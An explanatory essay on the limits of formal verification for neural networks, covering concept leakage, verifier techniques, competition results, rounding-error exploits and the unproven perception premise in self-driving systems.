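A score can hold more information than a yes or no. Suppose the car's two concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", and the training drivers also braked for cyclists. The network might learn to give "red light" a score of 0.95 for a red light, 0.30 for a cyclist with no red light, and 0.02 for an empty road. If the threshold for "true" is 0.5, the symbol's measured accuracy is 100% across these three cases. But the final layer receives the scores themselves, so it can learn to brake whenever the "red light" score is above 0.2, which makes the car brake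 for cyclists too.

Researchers call this leakage. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found that the concept representations in such models encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully work.

Leakage becomes a problem when somebody assumes that a concept's score represents only what the concept is named for. If the ambulance's engineers set the "red light" score to zero during emergencies, they will also switch off braking for cyclists. Neither the specification nor accuracy tests on the concepts will show this.

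The obvious fix is to pass on only "true" or "false". The car then loses its information about cyclists and brakes less well, at least until somebody adds "cyclist" as a concept. That is inconvenient, but I think it's better, because the gap in the specification is now visible in the car's behaviour.

Concept bottlenecks also learn the final rule, which can be wrong even when the concepts are accurate. If every training example with a pedestrian also has a red light, the final layer can learn "stop if red light" and ignore pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules "joint reasoning shortcuts". They report that these can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts and that concept labels alone don't eliminate them.

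### What the remedies cost

For the car with its fixed rule, one can count what each remedy achieves:

| What the developers add | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| A penalty if the symbols don't allow the scene to be reconstructed | 6 |
| Training on the ambulance's rule as well | 4 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" only | 4 |
| Each symbol depends on one concept, but nobody fixes which | 2 |
| Each symbol depends on its own concept | 1 |
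| Labels for both concepts in all four states | 1 |

The reconstruction penalty works because it prevents the network from mapping two different states to the same symbol. The only mappings left are the six permutations of the three stop states. The penalty needs no labels, but the system has to learn to reconstruct its input from the symbols, which is manageable for images of digits and very hard for street scenes.

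Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and their main drawback is the time people spend producing them. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, since a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are over two million combinations. It takes less work to label a few typical examples of each concept and make the network classify by similarity to them, which works if the concept has a recognisable look. Developers can also have a large pretrained model produce the labels, but Marconato and colleagues cite recent findings that such models can fail to identify even basic visual concepts.

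Training on several tasks that share concepts may remove the need for concept labels, but the choice of tasks matters a lot. In the example with two sums, one could also ask which digit is larger. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still answers every question correctly. The overview recommends asking for the product instead, and mistakenly claims that only the intended reading then fits. Exchanging 4 with 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same goes for 3 and 2. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit together does settle the digits. Experts can overlook a shortcut even in a problem with four symbols, which is a good reason to count shortcuts with a program.

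Another approach is to accept that the shortcuts exist and try to make the network uncertain wherever training leaves a concept's meaning open. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for all states that the data do not distinguish. Whenever the car has to stop, the network should therefore assign a probability of 1/3 each to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". A pedestrian and a red light then each have probability 2/3.

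Most hybrid systems can't represent this, because they treat the symbols as independent to save computation. If each symbol is independently false with probability 1/3, both are false with probability 1/9, so the car has that chance of "go" in a scene where stopping is certainly right. A method called bears avoids this by training several networks, typically five to ten, to learn different shortcuts, so that they disagree only where the meaning is unsettled. A more recent method, NeSyDM, gets a similar effect from a single network that fills in the symbols step by step.

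Uncertainty of this kind makes the ambulance safe but not very useful, because it would assign a probability of 2/3 to a pedestrian at every red light and stop every time. However, the uncertainty can be used to reduce the number of labels the network needs, by having people label only the symbols it is least certain about. This helps much less with an ordinary network that has a shortcut, because it is usually confident about its wrong symbols.

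People can also correct symbols after training. If the network has only swapped two meanings, renaming the outputs fixes the error. But only 6 of the car's 27 maps keep all the states distinct, and one of those is already right. The other 21 merge at least two states, and renaming can't separate them.

### A second network as the definition

The doubtful symbols discussed so far were inside the system, but some researchers deliberately put a learned concept into the specification. Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider proposed this in 2022 as part of what they call neuro-symbolic verification. Their example is the requirement that a self-driving car stop in front of a stop sign. A stop sign is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, but engineers can train a network to detect one.

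With N as the driving network and D as the detector, the specification becomes: for every image x, if D(x) is "stop sign", then N(x) is "brake". Both networks are mathematical functions, so this statement is precise and a verifier can try to prove it. How far verifiers get with networks of realistic size is a separate question. If the proof fails, the verifier may produce an image on which D detects a stop sign and N doesn't brake.

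The proof doesn't cover signs that D misses. If snow covers a sign and D doesn't recognise it, the condition is false, and any output from N satisfies the specification. False alarms make the specification too strict. "Every image" includes noise patterns that no camera would ever record, and D will classify some of them as stop signs. The proof fails unless N brakes for those too, even though they are irrelevant to road safety.

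In 2024 Ravi Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a vision-language model, in place of a purpose-built detector. CLIP has learned from captioned images to represent pictures and text in a common space of numbers, so one can measure how well a picture matches a word. A specification might then require that any image a classifier labels a truck match "wheels" better than "ears". To make this checkable, the team built a map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's. This avoids training a new detector for every concept, but it adds CLIP and the map to the trusted base, and CLIP's representation of "wheels" is itself learned from data. Marra and colleagues similarly warn that concept bottlenecks that get their concepts from pretrained models may inherit those models' conceptual errors.

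### Whether such a proof is circular

One could fairly object that this is circular. Verification was meant to avoid trusting a neural network, but this proof relies on another neural network to define a stop sign, so it shows only that two learned models agree.

Agreement can still be very valuable when the two networks' errors are unrelated. Suppose that, in 10,000 images with a stop sign, D misses the sign in 100 and N fails to brake in 100. If the errors are unrelated, the two sets will have about one image in common. D recognises the sign in the other 99 images where N fails, so each is a counterexample, and the proof cannot succeed until someone fixes them all. If instead both networks learned from the same data and fail on the same 100 snow-covered signs, these images contain no counterexamples. The proof may then succeed even though N still fails to brake for one sign in a hundred.

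A successful proof means that the driving network N can fail to brake at a real sign only where the detector D misses the sign. N's failure rate is therefore at most D's miss rate, as long as the proof covers all the images in question. D may be much easier to test than N, because it has only one task and people can measure its errors on labelled photographs without road tests. But D's miss rate is a statistical estimate for a certain kind of image, so the guarantee for N is statistical too, even though part of the argument is a proof.

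A specification is most circular when it uses the system's own symbol. The original proof about the car has this problem because the network that reports "pedestrian" to the rule also defines the word in the specification. The two can't disagree, so the proof only rules out mistakes in the rule and can never expose a mistake about pedestrians. Defining the word with a separately trained detector is better, and using one with different data and a different sensor, such as radar, is better still.

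Complete independence is probably impossible, since developers tend to use the same public datasets and the same few pretrained models. They can at least measure how often both networks fail on the same image by testing them on images that people have labelled. This again requires human labels for the concept, but only for a test set rather than all the training data.

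## What can be proved about a neural network

The stop-sign specification, which requires a driving network to brake whenever a detector finds a stop sign, is a claim about trained networks and every possible image. A neural network verifier is a tool that tries to prove such claims. Most verifiers work on one standard question. Given a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, is it true that

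for every x in X, f(x) is in Y?

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that f can produce from inputs in X, and the verifier must prove that this set lies inside Y.

### Pixels and aircraft

The most common claim is robustness. Let x₀ be a photograph, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The network gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score, c, is its answer. The network is robust at x₀ within a distance ε if

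f_c(x) > f_i(x) for every other class i and every x whose pixel values all differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

Researchers study this because changes too small for people to see can make a network change its answer. A common choice is ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, and if each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ pictures to test. The formula compares the network's answers only with its answer for x₀, so a network that misreads an 8 as a 5 can still be proved robust for that picture.

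ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is the standard example of a different kind of claim. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. The five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, including its distance, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advice. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the one using the network. Here X is a range of distances, angles and speeds, so a pilot could judge whether the property makes sense.

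### Bounding a small network

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common one in verification is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Here is a tiny ReLU network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so f is the distance between a and b, and its maximum is 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output is at most 1.5.

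Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the range of each quantity. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, both lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores how the two terms are related, just as the range-tracking tool did with x − x.

The verifier can split the problem into cases. If a is at least b, then a − b lies between 0 and 1 and the other term is 0, so the output is at most 1. The same holds with a and b exchanged. These two cases cover every input, which proves the claim. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting any case whose bound is still too loose.

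Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they keep a formula in a and b. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 and ReLU(b − a) ≤ (b − a + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds the two right-hand sides, a and b cancel and leave exactly 1. So linear bounds prove the claim without the split that intervals need.

A slightly larger network defeats linear bounds too. Add the terms ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(1 − a − b), which together give the distance between a + b and 1. The true maximum is still 1, but the methods give these upper bounds:

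| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| Linear bounds | 2 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the signs of a − b and a + b − 1 | 1 |

In each of the four cases, every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so the network's output is a linear formula. If a − b and a + b − 1 are both positive, for example, the output is (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, which is at most 1. The other cases give 1 − 2b, 2b − 1 and 1 − 2a.

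The strongest verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once. They usually also search for a counterexample, since one input that violates the property is enough to disprove it.

### Why exact answers can take very long

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that, apart from the activation functions, a network is just linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily. The activation functions make verification hard because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver that considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier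 tools, including those of ACAS Xu.

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can see why from 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets them all. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

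A ReLU network can represent any of these puzzles. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, "p or q or not r" fails only when p and q are 0 and r is 1. The neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron for each condition and adds up their outputs, so the total is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also adds ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p, which is 0 if p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has no solution exactly when the network's output is above 0 for every input. A verifier that could always check this quickly could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

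The NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a proof that there is none may be extremely long.

This is a result about the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all in 2026. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that could be either on or off, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

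### How far the tools get

The VNN-COMP competition gives each tool a list of claims to check, with a time limit for each claim. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, won both times.

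In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This flatters the field somewhat, because nearly a third of the claims concern tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those, the figure is 91%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Weights per network | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
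| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every claim about VGG-16, but there were only 18, and some allowed changes to just one pixel. It did not settle more than a third of the claims about the vision transformers, although these networks are about 2,000 times smaller.

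These percentages also don't show what share of ordinary photographs a tool could handle. For the 100-class pictures and the transformers, the benchmark organisers had removed images that a simple method could already prove, which makes the test harder than everyday use. On the other hand, the winning team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, alone or with others.

The benchmark closest to the self-driving car uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, on pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. Each claim is that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object after small pixel changes. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 claims. This year's version of the competition's standard format is the first that can express a claim about two networks at once, such as the stop-sign specification.

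Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Developers can train networks to be provably robust, and one benchmark uses six state-of-the-art networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 claims about the six networks.

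### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty in the main track. The competition penalizes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the totals are hard to interpret. Agate had 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. SobolBox reports some claims as proved after only sampling inputs, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

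Vibecheck came second and was one of the five tools without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A clean record in a competition doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, however. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually can't tell whether the claim is true.

On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. A program that answered "proved" every time would have received the same score as ACT. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by including false claims whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, and α,β-CROWN received its only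 penalty there.

A better remedy would be for verifiers to produce proofs that a small independent program can check, as provers do for Lean. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Users would no longer have to trust most of the verifier's code, though proof checkers can have bugs too.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and it uses softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Splitting into on and off cases makes neither operation linear. Researchers are working on tighter bounds, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) focuses on those for softmax. The transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, and their creators replaced one standard component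 with a simpler one to make verification feasible.

For language models, the results are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, keeps predicting the same next word after very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. The method widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor and then checks them against samples. With a factor of 2, the checks found no unsound result in 150 tests, but at one size of change the method certified 40% of predictions, down from 54% with a factor of 1.5. Choosing a factor because its bounds pass sampled checks doesn't prove that the bounds are sound. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

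In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark defines X as the smallest box that contains the numerical versions of a set of generated paraphrases. A proof covers every point in this box, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

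### Certificates that rest on sampling

Statistical methods can handle much larger networks, but they give a different kind of guarantee. The best known is randomized smoothing. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the network's most frequent answer. This majority vote is a new classifier. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability p above one half, then the vote stays the same for every image within a distance of

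r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.32. This is the ordinary straight-line distance across all pixel values. Spread evenly over a picture with 3,072 values, it allows each to change by about one and a half brightness steps.

The formula is a theorem that holds whatever the network's internal structure. But nobody can calculate p exactly, so the user estimates a lower limit from samples and accepts a small risk, often 0.1%, that the estimate is too high. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so the network on its own may still change its answer within that distance. Each vote can require thousands of runs of the network.

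Other statistical certificates allow some inputs to fail. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some source all pass a test, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from that source would fail. That may be enough for random sensor noise, but it is of little use against an attacker, who will search for the inputs that fail. NNV, another tool in the competition, uses a statistical method for some larger networks, and its developers state that this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to bound probabilities for language models.

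### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so a property that has been correctly proved can still fail when the network runs. Bentley's proof about binary search had a similar gap, because it ignored integer overflow.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled out such mistakes. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just accepted the network as robust there. They then looked for the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and added random changes of about two ten-millionths until rounding errors changed the answer. Rounding errors differed between ways of running the network, on an ordinary processor or a GPU, so each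 needed its own images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found such failures around unaltered test images.

A more careful verifier can allow for its own rounding and still miss this problem, because the order of the additions also affects the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. A computer that works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software and even the number of images in a batch.

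In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like this into a network that reads handwritten digits, as a hidden switch. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a single GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten. The team tried ten verifier set-ups, including three of β-CROWN, on which the competition's winner builds. All ten detected the easiest switch that depended on the order of sums, but none detected the switch that depended on precision or the hardest order switch, although the latter was never triggered in any environment the team tried.

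Somebody has to plant such a switch, so the danger is greatest when a company verifies a network from an unknown source. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the proven margin is very small. If a verifier proves that the correct class's score leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can't shift any score by more than 0.0001, the conclusion still holds. But somebody has to establish the 0.0001 limit for the actual hardware and software.

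Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the arithmetic exactly, or at least conservatively, in both the verifier and the running network. Developers can also avoid the problem by using quantized networks, which calculate with a limited set of whole numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the real output if the verifier follows the same fixed order of operations as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding. They don't offer a finished tool, and a fixed order may well slow the network down, since GPUs are fast partly because they can do sums in whatever order is convenient.

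VNN-COMP also faces this problem. Since 2026, its organisers have checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and they don't penalise a tool if the output misses by up to 0.0001. They concede that no verdict on a borderline case holds for every implementation.

### Whether the region is the right one

Even a perfect proof about the deployed network covers only the region X. For images, X is usually the set of small changes to the pixel values of one photograph, which leaves out many images that mean the same thing. If the camera moves and the image shifts sideways by one pixel, values along a sharp edge can change from black to white, putting the new image far outside X. An image of the same pedestrian in a different coat is also far outside X.

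A larger ε doesn't solve this. At ε = 0.5, the region around every photograph includes the same plain grey image, so no network could label a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road differently and be robust at both.

Some benchmarks describe the changes in physical terms. In MetaRoom, the change is a movement of a robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims and refuted six. But the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. Other researchers define X with an image-generating network, but that network must then be trustworthy too.

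Proofs can be worth the effort for networks with a few physical inputs. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole range of encounters that engineers care about, rather than a neighbourhood of one example, and engineers can tell from its numbers which encounters it includes. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of about two minutes per claim, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. A quarter of the claims were false, and for each of these the engineers get a specific encounter in which the network violates the property.

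There are similar results for other controllers. One benchmark tests whether networks with two to six inputs that certify a controller as safe are right everywhere in a bounded range of states. Several tools proved six of its 12 claims and found counterexamples to the other six. Another benchmark tests whether a neural controller can keep a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of its 80 claims and refuted the rest. The drone is modeled by a small network trained to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions, so the results depend on how accurate that imitation is.

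## Checking the program and checking the perception that feeds it

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, since the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

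Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the situation, which leaves some things out. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model contains missiles but no moon, a program that mistakes the moon for missiles can still satisfy its specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

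Logic has a precise theory of how a program relates to a model. Smith says that nobody has a comparable theory of how a model relates to the world, although systems commonly fail because the two don't match. Simulation doesn't help, because programmers build the simulation from a model too. If they forgot the moon when they wrote the specification, they will probably leave it out of the simulation as well.

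Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith overstates the problem. For a chip that multiplies numbers, the requirement is itself mathematical, so a proof can establish it as long as the hardware behaves as specified. When a system depends on people, engineers can state the requirement as a conditional, such as "if the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft behaves in a specified way." Ladkin accepts that it may be hard to ensure the "if" part is always true, but he says this doesn't make the conditional less rigorous.

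Formal verification can easily prove that if a self-driving car's neural network reports every pedestrian, the car will brake for every pedestrian. But the proof assumes that the network does report every pedestrian, and almost everything that could go wrong is a failure of that assumption.

### The missing premise

A proof that the car never hits a pedestrian could have three premises:

1. Whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path, the network reports "pedestrian".
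2. Whenever the network reports "pedestrian", the software turns the brakes on.
3. Whenever the brakes come on, the car stops in time.

The second premise follows from the rule, and engineers can support the third with physics and brake tests. There is a simple argument that nobody can prove the first. The first premise covers every image that the camera could record with a pedestrian in the car's path. A proof about all these images requires a formal definition of the set, and the only definitions anyone has are stand-ins: a collection of photographs, a renderer (a program that draws pictures of three-dimensional scenes), a network that generates images, or another classifier. A proof can therefore cover only the stand-in, and engineers have to check by observation how well it matches what the camera records on real streets.

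The proof doesn't need this premise in exactly this form. The car might brake for any solid object that its radar detects, without identifying pedestrians, or it might have several chances to detect each person. A train in a sealed tunnel may not need a pedestrian detector. But if a requirement is about people, and the system gets information about people only through sensors, the proof always needs some premise that connects the sensor readings to the people. If the rule is reversed, so that the car moves only when the network outputs "road clear", the proof needs the premise that the road is clear whenever the network outputs this.

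Engineers can narrow the premise so that it doesn't cover all images of pedestrians, for example by restricting it to dry roads in daylight or to one bus route. This makes errors less likely, but people on that route can still wear or carry anything and stand half hidden behind a van. Engineers can also change "whenever" in the premise to "in 99.9% of cases", but they then need to know how often each kind of case occurs on the street.

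The claim that nobody has a formal definition is the most open to challenge, because it depends on the object. If a robot looks at a flat black-and-white marker of known size, engineers can use geometry to write a formula that predicts the image fairly well from the robot's position. Similar formulas exist for a laser scanner in a corridor with plain walls, although real laser beams sometimes bounce off a surface and never return. Nobody has written such a formula for pedestrians, and I don't see where one would come from, but that doesn't prove it's impossible.

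Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that nobody can prove the premise. The premise can still be true, and engineers can collect evidence for it. Researchers have found several ways to combine such evidence with a proof.

### Proofs over generated images

One approach is to train a network to generate the images and then prove something about all the images it can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz of Stanford led this work. Guy Katz, who presented Reluplex, is a different person.) A camera on the wing films the runway, and a network estimates two numbers from each image: p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway in degrees. A simple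 formula then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The team wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a generator on them. The generator produces a runway image from p, θ and two more numbers, which represent other variation such as how much of the dashed centre line is in view.

The team then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can handle it. They divided the possible combinations of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of steering angles the controller could output for any image the generator can produce there. They used these ranges and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

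The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading isn't too far off. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it is near the centre after 16 seconds and stays there. The method is inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

All of this holds for the generated images. To find out how well they represent the simulator's images, the team calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Most of these distances were small, and the worst case was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is useful evidence, but a small distance between two images doesn't guarantee that the controller steers the same way for both. The measurement also covers only images from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so it provides no evidence about rain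 or a real camera.

The images are also very simple. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) made the proof possible by reducing colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128, and by replacing the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. A street with pedestrians would need far more detailed images and a far better generator.

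### Proofs around one image

Another approach is to start from a real photograph and treat the networks and the logic rules as one system. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems like DeepProbLog. In its driving example, one network gives the probabilities of "red light" and "car in front", and another selects "brake" or "accelerate". The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front.

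The method turns the rule into arithmetic. The rule is satisfied if the car brakes, or if it accelerates and there is neither a red light nor a car in front. Suppose the networks give 0.7 for "brake", 0.3 for "accelerate", 0.6 for "red light" and 0.8 for "car in front". The probability that the rule is satisfied is then

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724

This formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the team can attach it to the networks as an extra layer and run an ordinary network verifier on the combined system. The verifier calculates how low the result can fall when the pixels change slightly. If the result stays above 0.5, the team counts the system as robust for that photograph.

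Exact bounds are very hard to calculate. Even when the range of every symbol's probability is known, the lowest result can occur at any combination of upper and lower limits, and n symbols have 2ⁿ such combinations. The team therefore uses sound but approximate bounds. In their tests, this method scaled exponentially better than exact solvers, and they could apply it to real dashcam images.

However, the proof does not show that the symbols describe the street correctly. Suppose the light is red, but the network assigns probabilities of 0.01 to "red light", 0.01 to "car in front" and 0.99 to "accelerate". The rule is then satisfied with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If small changes to the pixels barely affect these numbers, the verifier will prove that the system robustly obeys the rule, even though the car drives through a red light.

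Wrong symbols may also make a system easier to attack. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which hybrid models with reasoning shortcuts could be as accurate as other models but were more vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs.

### How much error the program can tolerate

Engineers can ask how wrong the perception may be before the rest of the proof fails, without proving anything about images. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives the example of a car driving in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small neural network uses the last two readings to adjust the car's sideways speed. The team proves that the car stays on the road as long as the sensor is off by at most 0.25 and the wind speed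 changes by at most 1 per unit of time.

The proof needs the network to have one property. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25

If the car keeps moving sideways as it did in the last step, its next position will be twice its current position minus its previous one. The network's output corrects this, and the property keeps the corrected position within 1.25 metres of the centre. The calculation uses the current reading twice and the previous one once, so sensor errors of up to 0.25 metres per reading can add 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres. A change in the wind can add another metre, which brings the total to 3 metres, half the width of the road.

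The team proves the part about the car in Agda, a proof assistant like Lean, and proves the property of the network with a network verifier. The two proofs are hard to connect because the network doesn't receive readings in metres. Other code first converts them from the range −4 to 4 into numbers between 0 and 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the limits −1.25 and 1.25 become 2.75 and 5.25. If an engineer makes a mistake converting the property by hand, both proofs can be valid but fail to combine into a proof about the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. In their language, Vehicle, an engineer writes the property once, in metres, and a compiler translates it for training, for the network verifier and for Agda.

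Vehicle closes a real gap by providing a complete chain of proof from a network's weights to the position of a car, but the proof still assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3, the errors can add 0.9 metres, which brings the total to 3.15, and the proof fails. The manufacturer of a simple distance sensor may be able to guarantee such a limit. If the position comes from a camera and a neural network, the limit is again the missing premise, though in a form that is much easier to test.

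A perception contract sets this kind of limit for each true state of the world by specifying which perception outputs are compatible with the proof. For a car 1 metre left of the centre, the contract might allow any output between 0.75 and 1.25 metres. In 2023, Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh and colleagues showed how to derive such contracts from a limited set of images. They tested the method on a lane-keeping system for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows rows of crops. The proof establishes that the system is safe as long as the perception outputs stay within the contract. Engineers use further images to measure how often they do.

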